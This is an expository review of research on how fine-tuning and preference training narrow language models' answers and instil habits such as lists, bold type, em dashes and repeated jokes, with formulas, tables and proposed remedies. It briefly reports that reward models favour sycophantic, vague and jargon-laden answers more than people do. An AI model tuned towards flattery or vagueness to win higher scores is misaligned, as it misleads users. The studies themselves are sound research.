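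The developers knew that a teacher model's traits could carry over, so they removed examples that mentioned other AI developers, repeated themselves excessively, or had reasoning with too many Chinese characters or signs of Chinese political values. None of the filters they list targets bullet points, hedges or tone, so any such habits in DeepSeek R1's chat answers could have passed into Think's training. The DPO stage also used answers from another model, Qwen3 32B. Further SFT on those answers made Think worse, so the developers paired them with deliberately poorer ones and trained Think to prefer the better answer in each pair. Human raters' preference for familiar wording, a common explanation for narrowing, could have affected these pairs only indirectly.

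There is separate support for the idea that SFT moves diversity towards that of its examples, whether that means up or down. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, start from the probability $C$ that two independent answers to one prompt coincide. Writing $p$ for the distribution the examples come from and $q$ for the model's, they prove that

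$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The next-token loss on new examples from $p$ is lowest when this KL divergence is zero, so a model close to that minimum must repeat itself about as often as its source does. The bound holds whether the source is varied, such as thousands of people, or narrow, such as a single teacher model.

Skobelev and colleagues tested this on four assistants with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, three of them repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real respondents to social surveys. After training on enough survey answers, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, the researchers measured how similar the programs were. Some assistants started out more varied than human programmers and others less, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level. The experiments support the mechanism,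 but they used small models learning from human answers, so they don't show how much of Olmo 3's narrowing it explains.

In Olmo 3 itself, other things always changed along with the number of teachers. Instruct's SFT data also dropped the written reasoning and added examples of calling outside software, and its training started from a different model. If a model's answers have already narrowed, training on almost any new data might widen them again.

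Karouzos and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that writing out the reasoning narrows the answers that follow. They made the Think models skip it by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section, and they report that diversity did not recover on any task. This is true of the 12 tasks other than summarising, where diversity averaged 0.12 with or without the reasoning. They don't discuss the exception, which is summarising. When the final model summarised Reddit posts without reasoning first, its diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Those summaries beat the reference summaries in only 13 per cent of comparisons, down from 38, so some of the added variety was probably error.

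The two routes also ended close together, at 38 and 34 per cent of the base level. The paper's conclusion is that the data determine when and how sharply a model narrows, but not how much it narrows in the end. This is hard to establish from two routes that share their first round of SFT.

### Similar meaning in varied words

The answers narrowed in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues also counted the distinct words and short phrases in each set of 16 answers, adjusting for length, and this score mostly held steady or rose. For stories, it rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They take this to mean that the trained models express much the same content in varied language, which is probably part of the explanation. But the count pools all 16 answers, so a base model that repeats phrases within one story also gets a low score. Some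 of the rise may therefore reflect less repetition within each story.

A fall in semantic diversity can also be an improvement, if the answers that disappear are wrong. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured diversity across all 16 answers and then across only the correct ones. For HumanEval, a set of Python problems, less than a tenth of the fall remained when only correct answers were counted. The share was 38 per cent for a second set of Python problems (MBPP), 57 to 64 per cent for maths and 83 per cent for IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable requirements. The average scores in their appendix imply larger shares for Think on maths (about 70 per cent) and MBPP (about 65 per cent), so the order of the tasks is more certain than the exact percentages.

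School maths problems show both effects. The base model got about half of its 16 attempts right, and the correct ones amounted to 1.7 distinct answers. Think got about 15 right, and those amounted to 1.3 distinct answers. Taking the most common of the 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4, because combining near-identical attempts adds little.

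IFEval is the most relevant of the six to default style, because its instructions fix only a few features of the answer, so a correct answer can be written in many ways. Most of the narrowing on IFEval remained among correct answers, which suggests that the models had settled on particular ways of answering in addition to making fewer mistakes.

### Questions about values

One of the steepest falls was on PRISM, a collection of prompts in which people from many countries raise personal values and contested topics. Think's diversity fell by 78 per cent, from 0.41 to 0.09, and it had lost three-quarters of the base level by the end of SFT. Karouzos and colleagues argue that two teachers cannot represent the range of perspectives such questions call for. But Instruct, which was trained on broader data, also ended at 0.09, so a final loss of this size isn't unique to Think or its two teachers.

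Questions about values have no answer key, so the researchers couldn't separate good narrowing from bad. Some of the lost 78 per cent of variety was presumably not worth keeping, because the base model's answers may include rambling or irrelevant text, and the GPT-4.1 mini judge chose Think's answer in 94 per cent of comparisons.

The researchers also used a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers support or contradict each other. Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, while Instruct's agreed slightly more. The researchers could not tell whether Think's contradictions came from different stances or from incoherence.

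Balanced answers would also produce low diversity. Suppose a base model argues for a policy in half of its attempts and against it in the other half, while an assistant sets out both cases every time. The assistant's 16 answers will look much more alike, although each contains both views. Lake and colleagues found something close to this in Llama 2. The PRISM result is as consistent with this explanation as with the assistant taking the same side every time.

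The same problem arises with lists, because a model could write 16 bulleted lists about quite different things and score as diverse, or write 16 similar paragraphs without bullets and score as narrow. These results can suggest which stage could have fixed a habit, but confirming it would require counting how often the habit appears at each stage.

### Traces of style at each stage

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines style more directly, and in a larger model. It had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue human stories from partway through, using stories from *The New Yorker*, writing workshops and an open website. In the *New Yorker* stories, the human writers alternated more than the models between staying with a subject and moving abruptly to another. The base model's pacing was 8 per cent less uneven than theirs, the SFT version's 15 per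 cent and the final version's about 22 per cent. The final version's continuations of the three kinds of story also differed from one another in style by more than 90 per cent less than the human ones did.

The answers of a larger model from the same developer also narrowed, and for this model preference training clearly narrowed them further after SFT. The drop at SFT is the least certain, because the base model received bare text and the later versions received a chat instruction. Li and colleagues also say they cannot tell from their design which data or rewards were responsible.

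Anand and colleagues found that, in many models, a single direction in the activations carries much of the assistant style. In an appendix, they looked for such a direction after each training stage of Tülu 3 8B and Olmo 3 7B Instruct. The table shows how many percentage points the Pangram detector's flagging rate fell when they suppressed that direction. A negative number means the rate rose.

| Genre | Tülu 3: SFT | Tülu 3: DPO | Tülu 3: RLVR | Olmo 3: SFT | Olmo 3: DPO | Olmo 3: RLVR |
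|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College essays | 51.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −6.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Short stories | 56.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| News articles | 12.3 | 12.0 | 28.3 | −23.3 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| Opinion pieces | 36.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scientific abstracts | 59.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 9.4 | 22.0 | 14.0 |

Anand and colleagues conclude that the removable trace of style is generally strongest after SFT, and that later stages contribute in some genres, especially news and abstracts. The evidence for the first conclusion comes from Tülu 3. In Olmo 3, suppressing the direction after SFT made the text more detectable in four of the five genres, and the largest fall in the flagging rate came after DPO, in scientific abstracts. The Olmo 3 SFT version here started from Think, so it had already been through two rounds of SFT.

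A stage with a zero in the table may still have added style, and the style may remain in the model's text. Pangram flagged nearly all of the final Tülu 3 model's text, for example. DPO may have spread the style over many directions, so that removing any one of them left enough for Pangram to detect.

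## Lists and bold text: how a preference in the ratings becomes a default

Lists and bold text are easy to count because they usually appear in a model's raw output as markdown, plain-text codes in which a hyphen starts a bullet point and double asterisks mark bold. Researchers can therefore measure how often they appear in the answers raters choose, how the reward model scores them, and how often the finished assistant uses them.

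### What raters and reward models choose

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted formatting features in four collections of preference data. The table gives the average length of preferred and rejected answers, and the percentage of each that contain lists or bold type.

| Collection | Judge | Lists: preferred / rejected | Bold: preferred / rejected | Words: preferred / rejected |
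|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | People | 38.8 / 31.7 | 7.6 / 4.5 | 192 / 160 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 61.7 / 50.0 | 42.8 / 16.8 | 325 / 239 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 34.5 / 27.9 | 3.2 / 2.6 | 198 / 175 |
| RLHFlow | Mixed | 15.0 / 10.8 | 2.4 / 1.7 | 167 / 140 |

The human judgments come from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models. The answers they preferred contained lists 7 percentage points more often than the ones they rejected. But the preferred answers were also 20 per cent longer, and a stronger model may write both better content and more lists. The counts alone can't show whether visitors preferred the lists, the length or the content.

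To isolate the effect of format, Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a formatting feature, such as bold text or a list, removed it, and had a judge compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each feature. A judge with no preference about format would pick each version half the time. Counting ties as half, GPT-4 Turbo picked the bold version 89.5 per cent of the time and the list about 76 per cent. It called just over half of the list pairs ties, and the detailed counts imply 71 per cent rather than 76. GPT-4 also ranked one solution to a trigonometry problem below another, then reversed the ranking when the researchers put the lower-ranked solution's key terms in bold.

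Five of the six open preference models in the same test chose bold at least 77 per cent of the time. They varied much more on lists, from no preference to 94 per cent. One of them, OffsetBias, is a version of another model in the test that was retrained to remove several known biases, not including format. It chose lists 84 per cent of the time, up from 68.5 per cent before the retraining.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

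No humans judged the stripped pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had both people and models judge similar pairs covering five features: length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to add more of one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared only the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting were present in both versions. There were 100 pairs for each feature, and each pair was decided by a majority of three people.

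For pair $i$, let $\Delta s_i$ be the reward model's score for the version with more of the feature, minus its score for the other version. Let $h_i$ be one if most people preferred the version with more of the feature, and zero otherwise. The two measures are

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

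Skew is how often the model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is how often the model and the majority of people disagree.

On average, four reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5 per cent of the time, and people chose it about as often. Miscalibration was about 15 per cent, the lowest of the five features. People seem to want lists, at least in answers to the short, single-sentence questions used here.

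The reward models agreed with people mostly because both usually chose the list, and there is little sign that the models could identify the questions that were exceptions. Two judges who each independently picked the list in 89.5 per cent of pairs would disagree on about 19 per cent of them, and the reward models disagreed with people only slightly less often than that. There is also some doubt about how the researchers built these pairs, because the paper's appendix repeats the instruction for removing flattery where it should give the one for removing structure, probably through a copying error.

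Jargon and vagueness gave very different results, with miscalibration above 50 per cent for both. The reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5 per cent of pairs, while people chose it in only 20.9 per cent. Judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree about 49 per cent of the time, so there was no sign that the models favoured technical terms where people found them useful.

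In the vagueness test, the reward models scored the broader, less specific answer higher about 61 per cent of the time, well above the human rate. The questions were about language-processing research, and the three human judges were the researchers themselves. Layout may also have affected the scores. In the paper's printed example, the vague answer is a series of labelled headings ("Data Utilization", "Diverse Applications"), while the specific answer is ordinary prose. A reward model that gives higher scores to structured text could favour the vague answer for that reason.

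Longer answers often contain more information, so people may choose them in ordinary comparisons without liking the length itself. A reward model trained on those comparisons can still learn to reward length. When people compared two versions of the same answer, they chose the longer one only about a third of the time, while the reward models chose it 60 per cent of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples of the reward models' training data. When exactly one of two answers was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. The gap between this figure and the 89.5 per cent in the test pairs doesn't show that training amplified the preference. The training pairs also differed in content, which often decided the choice. In the test pairs the content was nearly the same, and skew counts any difference in score, however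 small. A reward model that gave lists a small, constant bonus would therefore choose the list in every pair with otherwise equal scores. Majority voting raises the human figure too. If three people each choose the list 80 per cent of the time, the majority chooses it 90 per cent of the time.

### A small dose of biased data

A reward model can learn to prefer a format from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues took the UltraFeedback dataset, removed the pairs containing the format being studied, and added a small number of artificial pairs. In each artificial pair, the preferred answer had a list (or bold type) and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They then trained a reward model on this data and tested it on pairs made by stripping out the format.

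| Artificial pairs added | Chose the list | Chose bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not reported |

For lists, most of the effect came from the first 0.14 per cent, which is at most about 100 pairs. So few pairs can be enough because the two answers in each pair differ only in the use of a list, and the reward model can reduce its loss on these pairs only by scoring lists higher. Answers in ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once, so those pairs provide less evidence about any one feature.

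The experiment probably overstates how easily this happens by accident. Real raters rarely compare two answers with identical wording, and they never agree perfectly about which is better. The researchers also made the test pairs the same way as the artificial training pairs, so the reward model may have learned to recognise traces of the editing as well as lists. Still, ordinary preference data contains far more than 100 comparisons between a list and a paragraph.

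### From a mild preference to a default

Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's answers are lists before preference training, and that raters prefer lists 60 per cent to 40 when answers are otherwise equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the list's score is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. The closed-form solution for RLHF then multiplies the odds of a list by $\exp(0.405/\beta)$, which is the same as $1.5^{1/\beta}$:

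$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 58 and the share of lists rises to 94 per cent, so the four in ten raters who prefer a paragraph get one in only 6 per cent of answers. With the same raters and starting model but β at 0.5, the multiplier is 2.25 and the share of lists is 36 per cent.

Training in several rounds has a similar effect to lowering β. If the developer resets the reference model to the newly trained model after each round, the KL penalty starts again from zero and the next round multiplies the new odds by the same factor. With β at 0.5, three rounds would raise the share of lists from 20 per cent to 36, then 56, then 74.

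Zhang and colleagues trained assistants using a reward model whose training data included both kinds of artificial pair. They started from a version of Llama 3 8B whose only post-training was SFT, then ran three rounds of DPO. In each round, they reset the reference model and had the model being trained generate new answers for the reward model to score.

| Model | Answers with lists | Answers with bold |
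|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 27.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO, one round | 44.8% | 4.2% |
| DPO, three rounds | 55.6% | 26.9% |
| PPO | 46.9% | 22.7% |

The extra rounds mattered more than extra data. Each DPO run used about 60,000 prompts in total, but the three-round version was already about as biased after its first 20,000 as the one-round version was after all 60,000.

The reward model chose bold in 83 per cent of tests and lists in 80 per cent. Yet three-round DPO multiplied the odds of bold by about 100 and the odds of lists by only about 3. In the closed form, the change in odds depends on the size of the score gap, which these percentages don't measure. The gap may well have been larger for bold, since the researchers found that bold tended to dominate when they added equal amounts of both.

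Lists also became much more common without deliberate injection. Two other groups had trained the same starting model on larger collections of preference data, and their models wrote lists in 49 and 57 per cent of answers. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied DPO to Meta's finished Llama 3 8B assistant, which already used many lists. Lists became more common even with the reward model that had shown almost no preference for them in stripped pairs, probably because lists accompany other features it scored highly, such as length or coverage. The worked example excludes this effect by assuming that answers differ only in format.

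Developers can also select for format when they choose which model to release. If a judge like GPT-4 favours bold type, a heavily formatted model scores well on benchmarks that use it. Lambert notes that two of these benchmarks, AlpacaEval and WildBench, now correct for length. That correction does not remove a preference for formatting. When Zhang and colleagues ranked eight models with a reward model adjusted for lists and bold, all four Llama-based models fell by one to three places.

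### A case where the formula fails

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) test the amplification argument unusually directly, using MultiPref, a public collection of 30,847 judgments by 227 people, not counting ties. Raters preferred the longer answer by odds of 2.7 to 1 when it was at least one and a half times as long as the other. When only one answer contained markdown, they preferred it by the same odds. If a preference in the labels determined the outcome, DPO should have amplified both preferences.

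| Model | Tokens: before DPO | Tokens: after | Markdown: before DPO | Markdown: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 289 | 385 | 58.3% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 310 | 378 | 56.0% | 56.7% |

Answers became much longer, but markdown use increased only slightly, within the variation between training runs. With β at 0.1, the closed form would have multiplied the odds of markdown by about 18,000 and put it in virtually every answer.

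The KL penalty does not explain why the smaller model stopped short of using markdown in every answer. Going from 58 per cent markdown to 100 per cent would have required a divergence of only about 0.5 per answer. The model diverged from its starting point by roughly 13 per answer, or about 0.033 per token, mostly through other changes.

Part of the explanation may be that the preference for markdown itself was weaker than the 2.7-to-1 odds suggest, because answers with markdown may also have been longer or better. But this can't be the whole explanation. When Ferrara and colleagues estimated the preference for markdown during training, they got about two-thirds of the original value in log-odds, which would still predict markdown in more than 99 per cent of answers.

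The starting model also matters, because the researchers had already fine-tuned it on the answers that most raters preferred, so it may have learned much of their preference for markdown before DPO. DPO also had fewer comparisons to learn from for markdown than for length, since the two answers differed in markdown in 26 per cent of judgments and in length in 59 per cent. The comparisons came from a fixed collection, whereas Zhang and colleagues had the model's own answers judged.

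The table may also understate the increase in the share of markdown that users would have seen. Ferrara and colleagues adjusted the markdown rate to the answer lengths the model produced before DPO, so that short answers wouldn't look less biased. If longer answers contain more markdown, this adjustment removes any increase that came with the extra length.

DPO did teach the model a preference about markdown, which showed in how it scored other people's answers but not clearly in its own writing. A DPO-trained model can score an answer by how much training raised that answer's probability. On new judgments, the smaller model's scores predicted raters' choices 6.6 percentage points more accurately when the two answers differed in markdown than when they didn't. The closed form shows how a mild preference can become a default, but a developer can't tell from the odds in the ratings how far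 real training will take it.

### What the training text contributes

Preference training can only reweight formats that the model already produces, so the text it was trained on earlier also matters. Much of the well-organised writing on the web comes from sites that use markdown, such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) argues that the em dash, which many readers now associate with AI writing, is a trace this text leaves even in a model's ordinary prose.

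The argument is that markdown uses many dashes to open list items and separate sections, so a model trained on it learns to treat a dash as a boundary between units of meaning. If a user asks for plain prose, the model drops headings and bullet points but can keep the em dash, which is also normal punctuation. Post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit. Because the em dash has no function in markdown, the proposed link is a general sense of structure rather than a copied symbol.

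Freeburg had 12 assistants from five developers write essays on everyday topics, with and without an instruction to avoid markdown. Four also received a version that banned em dashes. The table shows how many em dashes they used per 1,000 words.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
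| No markdown or em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When told to avoid markdown, all 12 models dropped nearly all headings, bullets and bold type. Some kept using em dashes, while others almost stopped. Two Llama assistants used none with or without the instruction. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1's rate is within the human range.

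These results show that em-dash use varies greatly between assistants, and that banning markdown doesn't reliably remove em dashes. They are much weaker evidence that markdown is the cause. Freeburg interprets the dashes that survive in GPT-4.1 as markdown's structure carrying over into prose, and attributes their absence in Llama to post-training that suppressed the same tendency. Freeburg acknowledges that an account that fits both outcomes is hard to test. A better test would need a model trained on very little markdown, and none was available.

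The comparison with a base model doesn't settle the question either. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, which is less than a sixth of the human average. Its assistant version used none. Freeburg treats the four as a sign of a latent tendency, but any model trained on human writing would probably produce a few.

Across the 12 assistants, the rates of markdown and em dashes correlate at about 0.57, calculated from Freeburg's figures. That fits the markdown hypothesis, but the same correlation would appear if raters liked both. Freeburg discusses two other explanations, that the dashes come from digitised nineteenth-century books or that raters associate them with educated writing. Neither rules out the markdown hypothesis, and the experiments don't distinguish among the three.

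The evidence for lists and headings is firmer. Across its ten essays, the Llama base model produced 28 markdown features without being asked, while the assistant produced five. The model had therefore learned the formatting in pretraining, and post-training reduced it for this kind of task. Meta's slightly earlier Llama 3 8B assistant used lists in more than half of its answers to the varied requests in AlpacaEval, so a low rate in essays doesn't mean a low rate elsewhere.

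### Removing the preference

The simplest remedy is to delete preference pairs that contain lists or bold type. Zhang and colleagues tried this and lost 57 per cent of their data. The resulting reward model had almost no format bias, but its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell by 4 to 8 points in each category.

They had more success with a reward model that produced two scores, one for quality and one for format. A penalty discouraged the quality score from varying with the number of list items or bold words. This reduced the preference for lists from 92.5 per cent to 53, and for bold from 89 to 50.5, with little loss of accuracy. They used this reward model to rank existing assistants but did not train a new assistant with it, so its effect on an assistant's writing is unknown.

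Bharadwaj and colleagues tried counterfactual data augmentation, which adds training pairs designed to break the link between a feature and being preferred. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Feature | Skew | Miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
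|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The method clearly helped with vagueness and jargon, which the reward models had favoured far more than people did. For structure, it made the reward models choose lists less often, but their agreement with people stayed the same or fell slightly, which is understandable because people had liked the lists too. Lists appear only in the losing answers of the added pairs, so the reward model learns to count a list against an answer even when it would be useful. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

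Bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), the method that Ferrara and colleagues propose, leaves the data alone and changes the loss. The developer names a feature, and training estimates how much raters favour it:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_c - s_r) + \theta\,(d_c - d_r)\big)$$

As in ordinary DPO, $s_c$ and $s_r$ measure how much training has raised or lowered the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. $d$ is one if an answer has the feature and zero if it doesn't, and θ is the raters' estimated preference for the feature. If a formatted answer beats a plain one, a positive θ accounts for part of the win, so the model learns less from it. If the plain answer wins despite the raters' preference for formatting, the model learns more. When both answers have the feature, or neither does, θ has no effect.

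On MultiPref, this method removed about half of the length DPO had added, 45 to 51 per cent in the smaller model and 46 to 50 per cent in the larger. DPO had barely increased markdown in the output, so there was little to remove. The 6.6-point difference in the smaller model's accuracy fell to almost zero, and a similar difference in the larger model halved. The method worked best on an artificial test in which simulated raters favoured answers signed with certain kinds of name. There it removed 81 to 95 per cent of the shift DPO had caused.

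Correcting one feature can increase another. Ferrara and colleagues also tested R-DPO, an earlier method that adds a fixed penalty for length. At its published strength, it cut the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens, less than half their length before preference training, but Markdown rose to 70 per cent, compared with 62 per cent under ordinary DPO. BA-DPO lets a developer name several features at once, but the model can still learn any feature the developer overlooks.

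Developers also can't determine from the ratings how much to correct. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if every rater's preference for a feature falls and the feature's true value rises by the same amount, the model predicts the same votes. The data therefore can't show whether raters are biased towards lists or lists really are better. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature about as common as it was before preference training. For names in a signature, a developer can choose a fairer target, such as equal shares. Ferrara and colleagues offer no such target for length or formatting, because neither has an obvious fair value.

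## The pull towards the typical answer

Raters may also reward familiarity, though it is harder to count than lists or bold type. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which a chat assistant is asked five separate times for a joke about coffee and gives the same one each time: the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the statistical term for the most common value. The paper attributes much of it to typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text.

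### A bonus for familiar text

Their argument starts from psychology. People tend to like what they have met before, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters do this, the reward has two parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability the base model gives it, used as a proxy for familiarity. The weight α sets the size of the bonus.

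The next step is to put this reward into the closed-form solution for RLHF, with the base model as the reference. Since $\exp(\alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}} / \beta)$ equals $\pi_{\text{base}}$ raised to the power α/β, the result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. This leaves the base model's distribution raised to a power greater than one, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely.

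Suppose a base model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α equals β, so the power is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At power 5, the probabilities would be about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, even though raters thought all three answers were equally good.

A modest difference in quality can outweigh this bonus. With α and β both at 0.1, the least likely of the three answers would score the same as the most likely if its true quality were 0.18 points higher, a lead that by itself would win only 55 per cent of comparisons. The bonus therefore matters most when the answers are similar in quality, as with jokes, metaphors and names. This probably applies to wording too, since there are usually many equally good ways to phrase a fact.

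The reference is usually the model after SFT, so the first factor becomes $\pi_{\text{SFT}} \cdot \pi_{\text{base}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. Training then keeps the habits SFT introduced and adds a pull towards text that is likely under the base model. These two effects can conflict. Llama 2's base model mostly answered controversial questions with a short yes or no, so typicality bias alone would be unlikely to turn those replies into long balanced answers.

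### Measuring the bonus

To test for a positive α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They computed each answer's average log-probability per token under a base model, then estimated how well the difference within each pair predicted which answer was rated more helpful.

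The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When one answer was one standard deviation more typical than the other, its odds of being judged more helpful were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high. The estimates were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49, when using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, complete answer may be easier to predict than a muddled one with the same facts, in which case a preference for clarity would appear in the regression as a preference for typicality. In a second test, on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50, but this test did not control for quality at all. GPT-4 made the choices in one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, so human psychology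 can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers got the α of 0.57 by fitting to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. If every answer is 100 tokens long, the sum is 100 times the average, so the matching α is 0.0057. With β at 0.1, the power is then about 1.06, and the most likely of the three answers in the example rises only from 50 per cent to 51. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula would wrongly give a power of 6.7 and raise that answer to 97 per cent.

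The measured bonus can still have a sizeable effect. For two answers a full standard deviation apart, the closed form turns an odds ratio of 1.42 into $1.42^{10}$, or about 33. But three 100-token answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 hardly differ per token, so they get nearly the same bonus. When answers differ in length, a bonus on the per-token average no longer amounts to raising the whole answer's probability to a power. A bonus on the whole answer would also favour short replies, because every extra token lowers the total. The HelpSteer result is decent evidence that α is above zero, but it doesn't show how much sharpening occurs.

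### Losing the minority with a perfect reward model

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, blame the training objective instead. They assume a reward model that reproduces the raters' preferences exactly. Suppose 51 per cent of raters prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other. A model trained only to maximise the average reward would give the first answer every time.

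The KL penalty prevents that, but it also carries over the leanings of the reference model. For two answers A and B, with β at 1,

$$p_{\text{RLHF}}(A) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(A)\, p_{\text{raters}}(A)}{p_{\text{ref}}(A)\, p_{\text{raters}}(A) + p_{\text{ref}}(B)\, p_{\text{raters}}(B)}$$

A reference model asked to suggest a drink might choose coffee nine times in ten and tea otherwise, even though only 40 per cent of raters prefer coffee to tea. With β at 1, the formula gives coffee a share of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 86 per cent. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power and reduces coffee's share to 14 per cent. Neither setting reproduces the raters' split of 40 to 60.

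Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which a minority preference almost disappears. Other researchers dispute the role of the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward and treats the penalty as a counterweight. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the best solution under a KL penalty gives some probability to every option the reference model allows, though that probability could be as low as one in a million. The drinks example shows how these positions fit together, since a weak penalty lets the majority take over while a strong one preserves whatever the reference model already favoured.

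The experimental evidence for preference collapse is less direct than readers might expect from the name. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B and a smaller model, OPT 1.3B, and found that the reference model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect length is partly responsible, since the probability of a text shrinks with every token. A large gap in probability between two particular texts doesn't mean a minority view has vanished, because a model can express the same view in thousands of ways.

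Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, chosen so that if raters split 60 to 40 between two answers, the model does too. When the bonus applied to all possible text, OPT's output was barely recognisable as language, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense. The researchers then limited the bonus to text that was reasonably likely under the reference model. This version reduced the mismatch between the model and its reward model by 29 per cent for Llama and 41 per cent for OPT, compared with ordinary RLHF.

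The exponent $1 + \alpha/\beta$ combines both explanations. The 1 is the reference model's influence, which would remain even with perfect raters, and α/β is the addition from typicality bias. If α is zero and the answers are equally good, training leaves their proportions unchanged. Xiao and colleagues' mechanism can therefore explain why a leaning survives training, but not why an assistant repeats one joke more often than its base model does. Explaining that increase requires typicality bias, narrow SFT data or small, arbitrary differences in reward. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.3 points between two equally good jokes multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by about 20.

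### Predictable writing without a matching taste

If training rewards typical text, a model might also learn to prefer typical text when it judges other models' work. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* on two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. In each family, the base model and each later version wrote very short stories for ten prompts, for a total of 1,389 stories across both families. They measured how predictable each story was to the other family's base model, using that model's average next-token loss on the story, which they call surprise.

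Post-training made the writing more predictable. After SFT, surprise was 9.2 per cent lower than the base model's in OLMo-2 and 24.9 per cent lower in Zephyr. After DPO, the reductions were slightly smaller, at 7.0 and 24.0 per cent. The drop therefore came at SFT, before any training on preference pairs, as did most of the narrowing in Olmo 3's chat answers. If DPO had passed on a general preference for predictable text, surprise should have kept falling. However, when measured by each family's final model relative to its base model, the DPO stories were more predictable than the SFT stories. DPO seems to have moved the writing towards a style particular to each model family, at least in these two cases.

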